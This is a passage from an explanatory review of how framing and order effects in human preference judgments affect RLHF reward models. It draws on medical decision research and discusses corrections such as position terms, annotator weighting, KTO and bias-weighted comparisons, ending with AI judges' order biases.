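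The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and then leveled off without closing, even after about 77,000 comparisons. Both models learned from the same annotators' judgments, so those judgments cannot explain the difference. With another dataset, around 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on a third model family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

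The pretrained language models ranked the words the same way before any tuning. Llama put achievement words higher than Gemma did when the prompt asked for something good, and lower when it asked for something bad. So changing "best" to "worst" in a prompt can change how a model ranks words, even without training on annotators' preferences.

This makes pretraining a strong rival explanation for the earlier results, though not a proven one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured which kinds of words ranked highest, not how finely the models distinguished among good or bad words. They also did not vary the question annotators answered. A direct test would repeat the token exercise on the two reward models from the ideal test, one trained on answers to "which is better?" and the other on answers to "which is worse?".

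Agreement between reward models built on different language models would not rule out a framing effect. In these experiments, training on more preference data usually made the Llama and Gemma versions more similar. If the data contained a framing effect, both versions could learn it.

### Cognitive biases before and after tuning

Researchers have also studied where language models get human-like biases in general. In 2024, Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions often had stronger cognitive biases than the pretrained models they came from, which suggested that tuning contributed to the biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this by swapping the tuning data of two models.

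Researchers tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 biases, including the framing effect and loss aversion, by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias. If biases came mainly from the tuning data, models tuned on the same data should have had the most similar biases.

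The models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when the members of each group are much closer to each other than to members of other groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

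Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, which could account for some of the difference attributed to pretraining. Tuning clearly changed how strong the biases were. On one test of whether a believable conclusion sways a judgment about logic, tuning brought out large biases in opposite directions, moving the bias score from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretraining.

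The two findings are therefore compatible, because tuning can strengthen a bias while pretraining largely determines its direction. But Itzhak and colleagues studied instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, not training on human preferences. Their conclusion also describes the overall pattern across 32 biases, so the framing effect could behave differently.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been through pretraining and instruction tuning, which makes it hard to tell where a framing effect came from. If the reward model scores "90% survival rate" above "10% death rate", the difference could come from the annotators' preferences, the instruction data or the pretraining text. Researchers could measure the starting model's preference between the two phrases as a baseline before reward training, then compare how much it changes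 when the training data comes from groups of annotators who saw different presentations.

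## Which methods from medicine reduce framing effects while judgments are collected?

The best-supported way to reduce the effects of gain-loss wording is to describe both outcomes and add a chart that gives them equal weight. Counterbalancing is the standard remedy for order effects. It stops position from favoring one answer overall, but it doesn't make individuals less sensitive to position. Nearly all the trials involved people reading about risks, mostly medical ones, so there is little direct evidence about annotators.

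### Counterbalanced order

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position. A survey about two migraine drugs would put each drug on the left half the time, and annotation software can do the same with answers at no extra cost. In a large dataset, a coin toss for each pair is usually enough. With one judgment on each of 1,000 pairs comparing a newer model with an older one, it would put the newer model's answer first between about 470 and 530 times in 95% of projects. The split is less even in small subsets. Among 60 medical questions, the newer model's answer could come first as few as 22 times or as many as 38, so a developer who wants to study those questions separately should assign exactly 30 to each order.

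Balancing the order of answers still slightly shrinks the learned gaps between them when position affects judgments. Balancing works less well for wording, because showing one wording to half the annotators and the other wording to the rest produces a compromise between two sets of weights. Medical researchers have therefore looked for ways to show both wordings to the same person.

### Showing gains and losses together

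The sentence "90 of 100 patients survive and ten die" gives both outcomes, so neither should set the reference point alone. Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, tested this outside medicine. They told people either that a driving instructor's students passed their first test 85% of the time or that they failed it 15% of the time, and asked on a seven-point scale whether they would recommend him. The table gives the difference between the two versions in standard deviations. A positive number means people were more willing to recommend the instructor when the passes came first or stood alone.

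| Experiment | What people saw | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (141 students) | One outcome, in words | 1.08 |
| | One outcome, with a pie chart highlighting it | 0.94 |
| 2 (155 train passengers) | One outcome, in words | 0.62 |
| | Both outcomes, in words | 0.52 |
| 3 (149 train passengers) | Both outcomes, with a chart highlighting one | 0.36 |
| | Both outcomes, with a balanced chart | −0.25 |

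Stating both outcomes in words barely helped, because people were still influenced by whichever came first, so an order effect partly replaced the wording effect. A chart that highlighted one outcome also did little by itself. The framing effect lost statistical significance only in the third experiment, which combined both outcomes with a chart.

Gamliel and Kreiner's claim that the balanced chart eliminated the bias is a little too strong. With about 37 people in each group, the −0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.46, so a small effect in the usual direction is still possible. The charts also replaced the percentages in the text, so the experiment didn't test adding a balanced chart to a sentence that already contains numbers.

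In medical studies, people shown both the positive and negative outcomes tend to answer much like people shown only the positive wording. One trial in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* compared positive, negative and mixed descriptions of a more toxic but more effective treatment. People who read only the negative description found the treatment less desirable than the other two groups did. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* likewise reports that participants who saw survival figures, alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined toward surgery than those who saw only mortality figures.

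Better understanding may be part of the reason. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, randomly assigned 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia to see survival curves, mortality curves or both. Those who saw only mortality curves made more mistakes interpreting them. If the same is true of the cancer studies, the mixed version resembles the positive one because both are easier to understand than the negative one.

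Official health information rarely follows this advice. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe*, an audit published in November 2026, examined 182 documents. Only six fully met its criterion of describing outcomes as both gains and losses, and another nine partly met it.

For annotators, a developer could label one end of the response scale "A is better, B is worse" and the other "B is better, A is worse". Where two answers describe a medical risk differently, the screen could include a reference box with both the survival and death rates and a bar chart. The answers should stay as written. The box would help annotators notice that "90% survive" and "10% die" are the same fact, so that they judge which phrasing serves the user better. Nobody seems to have tested either idea, and a drawback of the box is that users won't have it.

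### Charts and absolute frequencies

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2010), in *How to Reduce the Effect of Framing on Messages About Health*, asked nationally representative samples in the United States (492 people) and Germany (495) to judge the risk of an operation after reading either the chance of surviving or the chance of dying. Pie charts and bar charts almost completely removed the difference in perceived risk between the two wordings, while icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols that each stand for one patient, reduced it less. People who were bad with numbers were more susceptible to the wording. Gamliel and Kreiner, who were trying to explain this result, point out that everyone saw the same chart whichever wording they read, and that it represented both outcomes equally, which may be why it worked. Participants judged how risky the surgery was but did not choose between treatments,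 which would be closer to annotation.

Icon arrays have better support as a remedy for another problem, denominator neglect, in which people compare the number of patients affected and ignore the totals. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes a study in which people estimated a drug's benefit from heart attack deaths, which were 80 of 800 untreated patients and five of 100 treated patients. The drug halves the risk, but 71% of people with poor number skills overestimated its benefit, apparently because they compared 80 deaths with five. When the groups differed in size, icon arrays cut the share of wrong estimates from 74% to 42% among people with poor number skills, and from 26% to 15% among the rest.

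Absolute frequencies, such as "three in 1,000", help readers who would otherwise see only a relative change or a vague word. The same review gives the example of mammography, which reportedly reduces deaths from breast cancer by 25%. In absolute terms, that is three deaths per 1,000 women instead of four. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 primer for people who write decision aids, notes that relative figures tend to make effects look larger and to reduce understanding.

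Describing risks in words leads to even less accurate estimates. A 2026 review, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, reports a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. But in another study of 187 people, absolute frequencies improved accuracy for only two of four side effects.

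Response scales for annotators also use vague words, such as "much better". A developer could instead ask how many of 100 users would prefer answer A, so that all annotators answer in the same unit. However, annotators may not be able to estimate this well, and the question asks about other people's preferences instead of their own.

### Listing reasons before choosing

Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, had some students list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing one. Listing the disadvantages of surgery should make someone think about deaths even if the text mentions only survivors. The study's 102 students read three medical scenarios. Wording changed the control group's choices in two of them, but it had no significant effect in either of those two among students who made lists.

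The sample was small. If the researchers split the students evenly between conditions and wordings, each group had about 25 people, and the study could have missed a difference of 25 percentage points in treatment choice.

A related study raises more doubt. In *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, Woodhead (2006) gave younger and older adults lung cancer scenarios with the probabilities in different formats. A debiasing questionnaire seemed to work for the younger adults, but the older adults showed a framing effect in two formats with the questionnaire and in one without it. Barry Edelstein supervised this thesis and co-wrote the paper by Almashat and colleagues, so the two successes with young adults don't come from independent teams.

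Older adults who had cared for someone, received care themselves or known someone with cancer were less likely to show the framing effect. Annotators often judge answers about situations they have never been in, so they may be more susceptible to it.

An annotation screen could require one strength and one weakness of each answer before it unlocks the choice buttons. Writing reasons first avoids the problem in Wu's experiment, where people defended answers they had rejected, but it might lead annotators to overvalue whatever is easy to put into words. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that students who analyzed why they liked various jams agreed less with expert tasters than did students who only rated them. A factual error is easier to describe than a dull tone, so the method probably suits judgments of accuracy better than judgments of style. The extra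 time might double the cost of a short comparison.

### Training and practice

Medical surveys often start with a practice task, as in the studies by Ryan and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, but neither study tested whether practice made people less sensitive to framing.

The most relevant experiments on training come from AI research, and they had a different aim. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first posted in 2025 and revised in April 2026, deliberately used presentation to make people's choices follow the formula that the learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short routes in the delivery game described earlier. One formula assumes that people prefer the route that collects more points, and the other that they prefer the route with better decisions, measured by how far each move falls short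 of the best available one.

The researchers tested three changes in turn, each against a control group that saw the ordinary version. They first changed the interface to display the relevant number beside each route. This works only if the developer already knows the true reward, so it is a proof of concept. They then taught participants to calculate the number, using a worked example and practice with feedback, before the participants judged 50 pairs. Finally, the researchers changed only the question.

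| What changed | Intended focus | People (changed / control) | Did choices shift as intended? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
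| Training, then a new game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Points | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with tunnels | Overall result | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with tunnels | Decisions | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

People trained to count points did so, but the reward learned from their choices led to worse driving than the reward learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem, meaning that the reward could not be determined from the choices. Getting annotators to follow the assumed formula therefore does not guarantee a better result.

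Training people to judge decisions did not carry over to a second game with a spaceship and different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue, and these participants reported more trouble focusing than those trained to count points. There was also less room for improvement because the control group already judged mainly by decisions.

The evidence for training is weaker than the p-values imply (below 0.01 for every "yes" on choices), because the tests on the trained groups compared individual judgments, and each group's 500 judgments came from only ten people. The evidence in the last column is weaker still, because the researchers judged those results from performance curves.

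The two formulas also differ only because a route is a series of moves. The researchers note that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single decision, which removes this difference. Practice with feedback might still carry over. A developer could show trainees a pair in which the longer answer contains an error, let them choose, and then point the error out. This could reduce the influence of length or position, but it also teaches annotators what the developer wants. The resulting data would be weaker evidence of what they would have preferred without training. The paper cites other work in which people changed their judgments because they believed that an AI system would learn from them, so developers may need to be careful even when explaining what the task is for.

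### Letting people decline to choose

Many discrete choice experiments include an option to reject both treatments, since real patients can do so. In the logit formula, this adds a third term. If the value of no treatment is 0 and the migraine drugs keep their values of 1.6 and 0.8, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6}+e^{0.8}+e^{0}} = 61\%,$$

with 27% choosing Drug B and 12% choosing neither. Among the people who pick a drug, 69% still pick A, so the gap between the drugs is the same as before. The opt-out adds something that a forced choice cannot supply, which is whether each drug is better than nothing.

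An opt-out, like a tie button, reduces an order effect only if the people most swayed by position are the ones who use it, because it does not correct bias among people who still choose. A limited search found no trial that tested whether an opt-out reduces framing effects.

Annotators should have separate buttons for "neither answer is acceptable", "equally good" and "can't tell". The first is a judgment about quality, the second is a real tie, and the third may mean that the annotator lacks the knowledge to judge. Developers should count how often annotators use each button under each presentation. If "can't tell" is more common when the question asks for the worse answer than when it asks for the better one, discarding those responses leaves the two groups with judgments on different sets of pairs.

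### Checks that detect problems without reducing them

Some common features of health surveys check people's judgments without changing them. One is repeating a task, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for annotation, to measure how consistent people are. Another is including a task in which one option is better in every respect, such as a migraine drug that prevents more attacks and causes less nausea. Someone who picks the other drug may not be paying attention.

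Model answers rarely differ so clearly, but a developer can make a suitable pair by copying a good answer and inserting an obvious mistake. The better answer should appear on the left in half of the pairs, to catch annotators who always click on one side.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that an annotator resists framing effects, because the checks are easy by design. An annotator could reject every damaged answer and still favor the answer on the left when two answers are close in quality.

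Removing everyone who fails a check can bias the sample. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators are native English speakers, and 70% of them prefer answer A. A is full of idioms, so only 40% of the other 40 annotators prefer it. Overall, A wins 58% of the votes. Now suppose 10% of the first group and 50% of the second fail a check written in difficult English. If the developer removes them, A's share rises to 62% and its lead in Bradley-Terry score grows from 0.32 to 0.49. The remaining data look cleaner but underrepresent the second group's preferences.

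Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe a study in which Polish immigrants in Britain misjudged a treatment's benefit more often when they read about it in English than in Polish. A comprehension test in English would have excluded some people who understood the same facts in Polish.

Removing people can also undo random assignment. If one version of a task is more tiring, more people will fail its checks, and those who remain may be unusually patient. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* removed participants who were inattentive or misunderstood the game, then recruited replacements in the training and question experiments. Recruiting replacements keeps the groups the same size but does not correct any difference in patience between them.

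The health economists Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere argued in 2006 that respondents who seem irrational may be using information the researcher didn't think of. For example, someone might distrust a drug that looks too good for its price. Lancsar and Louviere advised against automatically deleting such responses. A safer practice is to set the exclusion rule in advance, find out who gives these responses and why, and report the results with and without those people.

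### Medical standards and disclosed RLHF practice

Medical standards treat presentation as part of a study's design. In its 2016 guidance on patient preference studies, the US Food and Drug Administration asks researchers to minimize cognitive biases such as framing and order effects. Its September 2024 draft revision covers a device's whole life cycle. ISPOR, the main professional society for health economics, published its latest general good-practice report on these studies in 2023. In the report, ISPOR recommends planning each study around its context, purpose, population, method and impact. This complements the society's older, more technical reports on designing choice tasks. The original International Patient Decision Aid Standards checklist called for decision aids to use both positive and negative frames. The group behind the standards also recommends charts, and it updated its evidence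 reviews in 2021.

Disclosed RLHF practice compares poorly. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because developers elicit, filter and combine human judgments. They examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onward, with particular attention to how companies select and instruct annotators. They conclude that current RLHF falls short of survey standards in four areas:

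- construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure
- the definition of the population whose preferences the data should represent
- the way developers combine judgments that disagree
- the interpretation of the results

Framing effects are mainly a problem of construct validity. If annotators' choices depend on which answer comes first, those choices don't measure helpfulness alone. A review of public documents can assess only what companies disclose, and OpenAI may well randomize answer order without saying so. A medical company that submits a preference study to a regulator has to explain how it asked the questions, but no comparable reviewer checks the surveys behind a reward model. D'Alonzo and colleagues call for far stronger transparency standards.

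### A protocol for 1,000 answer pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers and plans to collect three judgments on each pair from a pool of 40 annotators. She wants to balance the order of the answers, compare "which is better?" with "which is worse?", and measure random error.

Two orders and two wordings make four combinations, so each pair needs a fourth judgment. Twenty annotators are asked "which is better?" and twenty are asked "which is worse?" Each annotator keeps the same wording throughout, because someone who has answered "which is better?" 50 times could easily misread the other question. Two people from each group judge every pair, one in each order. A vote that B is worse counts as a vote for A. Each annotator judges 100 pairs in a separate random sequence.

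| Part of the plan | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Original plan, three per pair | 3,000 |
| Fourth judgment, to balance order and wording | 1,000 |
| Five unchanged repeats per annotator | 200 |
| Four pairs with one clearly better answer, per annotator | 160 |
| Five practice pairs with feedback, per annotator | 200 |
| **Total** | **4,560** |

The full protocol costs 52% more than the original plan. If the developer had already intended to buy four judgments per pair, the protocol would cost only 14% more, because balancing the frames would add no cost.

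With 4,000 main judgments, she can estimate how often the first answer wins to within about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if annotators differ in how strongly position affects them.

To test the wording, she has to decide in advance which kind of answer it might favor, such as the longer one. She can then compare how often longer answers win under each wording of the question. The margin of error on the difference is about three points if judgments are independent, but about six if annotators' rates of choosing longer answers vary by a standard deviation of eight points. Hiring more annotators to do fewer pairs each would help more than collecting extra judgments from the same forty.

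The 200 repeated pairs keep the same order and wording, and at least 20 other pairs separate each repeat from its first appearance. They measure consistency across the whole project to within about six percentage points. Checking individual annotators would take about 20 repeats per annotator, which adds another 600 judgments.

In two of the four easy pairs, the better answer is on the left. Someone who guesses has a one-in-16 chance of getting all four right. If failures occur mainly in the group asked for the worse answer, that question is probably confusing people, and the developer should fix it before she interprets any difference between the wordings.

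A developer with less money could keep three judgments per pair, use one wording, randomize the order and add 150 repeats. This would cost 5% more than the original plan. It would balance order and roughly measure random error, but could not detect an effect of wording.

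## Can framing effects be corrected afterwards, or avoided by using AI judges?

A developer can correct an order effect afterwards if the order varied and the software recorded it. Wording and format effects are harder to correct, because the correction depends on an assumption about what people would have preferred with a different wording or format, and reasonable assumptions can give very different answers. AI judges don't avoid the problem, because they have order and format effects of their own, which tests on people don't predict.

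### Correcting health values with prospect theory

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed formulas that correct people's answers about gambles for loss aversion and distorted probabilities. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and a related method in which people name the sure outcome they would accept instead of a gamble.

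Suppose a woman would accept a 10% risk of death to be rid of a condition, so the standard gamble values life with it at 0.90. If she treats life with the condition as her reference point, a cure is a gain of $1-U$ and death is a loss of $U$, where $U$ is the value the researcher wants. She has no preference between accepting and refusing the gamble when

$$w^{+}(0.9)\,(1-U) = \lambda\, w^{-}(0.1)\,U.$$

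Here $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ turn probabilities into the weights she gives them, and $\lambda$ is how much more losses count than gains. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply $w^{+}(0.9) = 0.71$, $w^{-}(0.1) = 0.17$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, so the corrected value is 0.71/(0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or 0.65.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. If she compares everything with death, both outcomes of the gamble are gains, and if she compares everything with full health, neither is. Loss aversion drops out in both cases. The equations in Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give these values:

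| Assumed reference point | Value of the condition | Yearly gain from a cure |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Full health | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Death | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Life with the condition | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The same treatment could therefore look twice as cost-effective under one assumption as under another. Researchers usually choose life with the condition, because that option stays fixed while the interviewer varies the gamble. This choice is plausible, and some experiments support it, but others suggest that some people use full health instead.

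Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested how well prospect theory reconciles different methods of valuing health. They had 65 economics students in Murcia value two health states in five ways, in sessions at least a week apart. Each state had three durations, which gave 60 comparisons between methods, and 44 of these showed a significant difference without a correction. Correcting with the 1992 estimates reduced this to 33, and using parameters fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15. The last figure overstates how well the correction works, because the researchers chose those parameters to bring the methods as close together as possible.

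In the later student experiment by Lipman and colleagues, the corrected values for slight problems with walking and everyday activities were 0.51 from the standard gamble and 0.49 from the time trade-off. The two methods agreed, but both could still be wrong. The official Dutch value for the same state is 0.88. The students' uncorrected answers were already below it, and the correction moved them further away. The agreement also depended on measuring each student's attitudes without assuming a particular shape for the curves. With standard formulas for the curves, the gap between the methods was 0.10, slightly larger than before the correction.

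*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) extended the approach to 150 members of the Dutch public. If someone would accept eight healthy years in place of ten impaired ones, the usual value of a year in impaired health is 0.80. If she counts losses double, the gain from eight years of better health must equal twice the value of the two impaired years she gives up. With $U$ as the value of an impaired year, $8(1-U) = 2 \times 2U$, which gives a corrected value of 0.67.

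For the worst health state, which most people considered worse than death, the average was −0.68 before correction. Correction lowered it to −0.94 under one assumption about the reference point and to −3.41 under another. No one knows which reference point people used, so for severe conditions the correction could add more error than it removes.

### Fitting a position term

Order effects are easier to correct because the annotation software can record which answer came first. A developer can add position to the usual loss for a comparison:

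$$-\log \sigma(\Delta + b z).$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and $z$ is 1 if the chosen answer appeared first and −1 if it appeared second. Training estimates the position effect $b$ together with the scores, and the developer leaves $b$ out when the reward model scores new answers.

Including a position term also corrects the shrinkage that remains when order is balanced. In the earlier example with a true gap of 0.50 and a strong position effect, balancing the order alone gave an estimate of 0.40. With a position term, the estimate would be 0.50 given enough data.

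Correcting for position requires both orders to occur often enough, though not equally often. Suppose a pair of answers has a true gap of 0.50, a position effect of 0.30 and 1,000 judgments. The margin of error on the gap is about 0.13 if each answer appears first half the time, and 0.14 if one appears first 70% of the time. It grows to 0.45 if only 20 judgments use the rarer order, and the correction is impossible if none do.

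The developer can also let $b$ vary with answer length or time in the session, as long as order varies within each length or time group.

Correcting for wording takes more than one extra term. A reward model could learn separate weights for "which is better?" and "which is worse?", but the developer would still have to decide which weights to use. Order has an obvious neutral case, in which position has no influence, but wording has no equivalent because every question has to use some words.

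### Weighting annotators and modeling conditions

Developers can also give some annotators' judgments more weight than others'. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, so annotators who seem more reliable have more influence on the labels. A later model, GLAD, also estimates each item's difficulty.

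These methods work well against careless annotators but can make a shared framing effect worse. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators pick the left-hand answer whenever a choice is close, while the other 20 judge the content correctly. If the better answer is on the left half the time, then in these close cases the 80 always agree with the majority and the 20 agree with it only half the time. A method that weights annotators by agreement would therefore give more weight to the 80 who choose by position.

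Filtering by consistency has a similar weakness if the order never changes. It can also change whose views count, as in the PluriHarms simulation.

Chew and colleagues split labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the annotator and the circumstances of the session. They found evidence for all three in a dataset where people judged how one sentence relates to another. Developers can use this split to decide what to fix, since unclear items need rewriting and tired annotators need breaks. But the method can detect the effect of circumstances only if those circumstances vary. If every annotator sees the same layout in every session, the effect of the layout looks like part of the correct label.

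Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to stress. They suggest that people who annotate under distressing conditions may start to reward different answers. In their model, the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on the annotator's state $s$:

$$P_s(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big).$$

An ordinary reward model fits the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data. If stress pushes most annotators in the same direction, neither averaging nor checks based on agreement will remove the shift. The paper contains no data showing that this happens. According to the paper, most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference ranking.

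To test the idea, a developer would need to know how long each annotator had been working, what they had just read and when they took breaks. Public datasets often include timestamps but rarely the other details, and some don't identify annotators. Companies may have better records, and keeping them costs much less than collecting the judgments again.

### KTO builds loss aversion into training

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses prospect theory for a different purpose. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to train language models on single answers marked good or bad, such as with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without paired comparisons.

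Let $u$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give an answer than the old one. KTO compares $u$ with a reference point $z$, which is an estimate of how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. The value of an answer is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(c(u-z)) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(c(z-u)) & \text{if the answer is bad.} \end{cases}$$

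Training raises the average value, so it makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. As in prospect theory, changes matter less far from the reference point. With $c$ set to 1, a small increase in $u$ for a good answer adds about 5.5 times as much value at the reference point as three units above it. The researchers replaced the original power curve with this S-shaped one because it is easier to optimize.

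Setting $\lambda_U$ to twice $\lambda_D$ makes bad answers count twice as much as good ones, which resembles loss aversion. But both weights are 1 by default, and developers often change them only to correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples.

KTO trains on an annotator's judgments without estimating her loss aversion or removing its effect. If she gives an answer a thumbs down because it says "10% die" instead of "90% survive", KTO trains the model to avoid that answer. The health corrections, by contrast, use an estimate of loss aversion to remove its influence from the recorded value.

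Either approach can make sense. Giving bad answers extra weight is reasonable if one harmful answer hurts a user more than one good answer helps, but this is a judgment about consequences and doesn't require annotators to be loss-averse.

### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to correct individual comparisons by adding a factor $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(\beta(r_A-r_B))$. When $\beta$ is high, choices closely follow the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, while a choice gives little information about them when $\beta$ is near zero.

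Developers usually use one $\beta$ for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the choice, then set

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big).$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $\theta$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10 (numbers invented for illustration), a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. If three choices with the 80% probability favor a wrong answer and one with the 20% probability favors the right answer, the right answer ends up ahead by about 2.6, whereas with equal weights it would be behind by 1.1.

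The estimate depends on the person's answer as well as the question. For example, many people think that a woman with an activist past is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who avoids this mistake keeps their full weight, even though the question is designed to mislead.

The main test used CogBias, which has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one and simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer. They trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before tuning, Mistral gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

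| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed weight | Correct answers, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices for each correct one, every fixed weight the researchers tried gave about the same poor result. This is expected, since using the same $\beta$ everywhere only rescales the scores. Optimization can also strongly amplify a bias. A model trained on labels that were wrong 75% of the time gave wrong answers about 98% of the time.

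When there were equal numbers of biased and correct choices, the choices cancelled out and contained no information about which answer was better. The improvement to 82.7% must therefore have come from the model that judged the bias and from the answers the researchers used to set it up. They checked its judgments on 20 labeled examples of each bias, reversed its scores where it tended to be wrong, and chose $k$ and $\theta$ using questions with known answers.

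The method also worked only for biases that the judge could identify. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed weight for all 21 biases that the judge identified over 85% of the time. For the four biases it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

In a smaller test, the method again did much better than fixed weights (49.2% against about 10%), but its advantage over the untuned model was not significant with only 21 test questions. Tuning on CogBias did not significantly reduce accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

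These results are promising for questions with correct answers, but many preference questions have none. To label 20 examples of biased preferences between two goldfish poems, someone would first have to decide which poem people ought to prefer. The method would also miss most order effects, because the judge is given the prompt, the answers and the choice, but not which answer the annotator saw first.

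### Whose preference is it after a correction?

All these methods except KTO replace what people said with what a researcher thinks they meant. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, especially when a language model overrules explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason less well. They add that a model should not learn the shortcuts people use to save effort, since users may then accept its answers without questioning them.

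This reply is convincing for the bank teller problem and for the lung cancer tables that many people misread, because most people would probably thank someone who pointed out their mistake. The reply is much weaker for the experiment on choosing and rejecting drugs, where neither answer breaks a rule of arithmetic and psychologists cannot determine which one reflects what people really want.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that such corrections assume everyone has a perfectly rational inner self, with complete preferences that psychology merely distorts. If people construct their preferences while answering, there may be no underlying preference to recover.

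However, a developer who ignores position is also interpreting the data, and probably less well, by treating every vote for the left-hand answer as a judgment of its content. A position term is easier to defend than most corrections because hardly anyone would say they want an answer to win for being on the left.

A researcher can also ask people whether they accept the correction. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker suggested correcting utilities by formula when researchers couldn't hold interactive sessions to deal with the biases. In the Dutch interviews, Lipman and colleagues showed people the values their answers implied and let them make changes. Depending on the health state, 38% to 69% left the value unchanged. About 72% of the changes people made were in the direction the correction predicted.

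People usually changed their answers by less than the correction did, though. One moderate health state averaged 0.80 at first, 0.76 after people revised their answers and 0.70 after correction. People may have adjusted too little because they had just seen the first number, or the formula may correct too much. The researchers accept that either explanation is possible, and that there may be no true value to check the answers against.

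A developer could do something similar by showing annotators the pairs where their preference changed with the order of the responses, then asking for a final decision. This would cost little if it covered only a sample of pairs. If an annotator still can't decide, that is useful information, and the developer can record a tie.

### Do AI judges have the same problem?

AI judges' choices can also depend on the order of the options, though these judges don't get tired and a developer can easily show them every pair in both orders. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) choose between résumés and between wall colors for a child's room. The options in each pair were close in quality. All three models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor.

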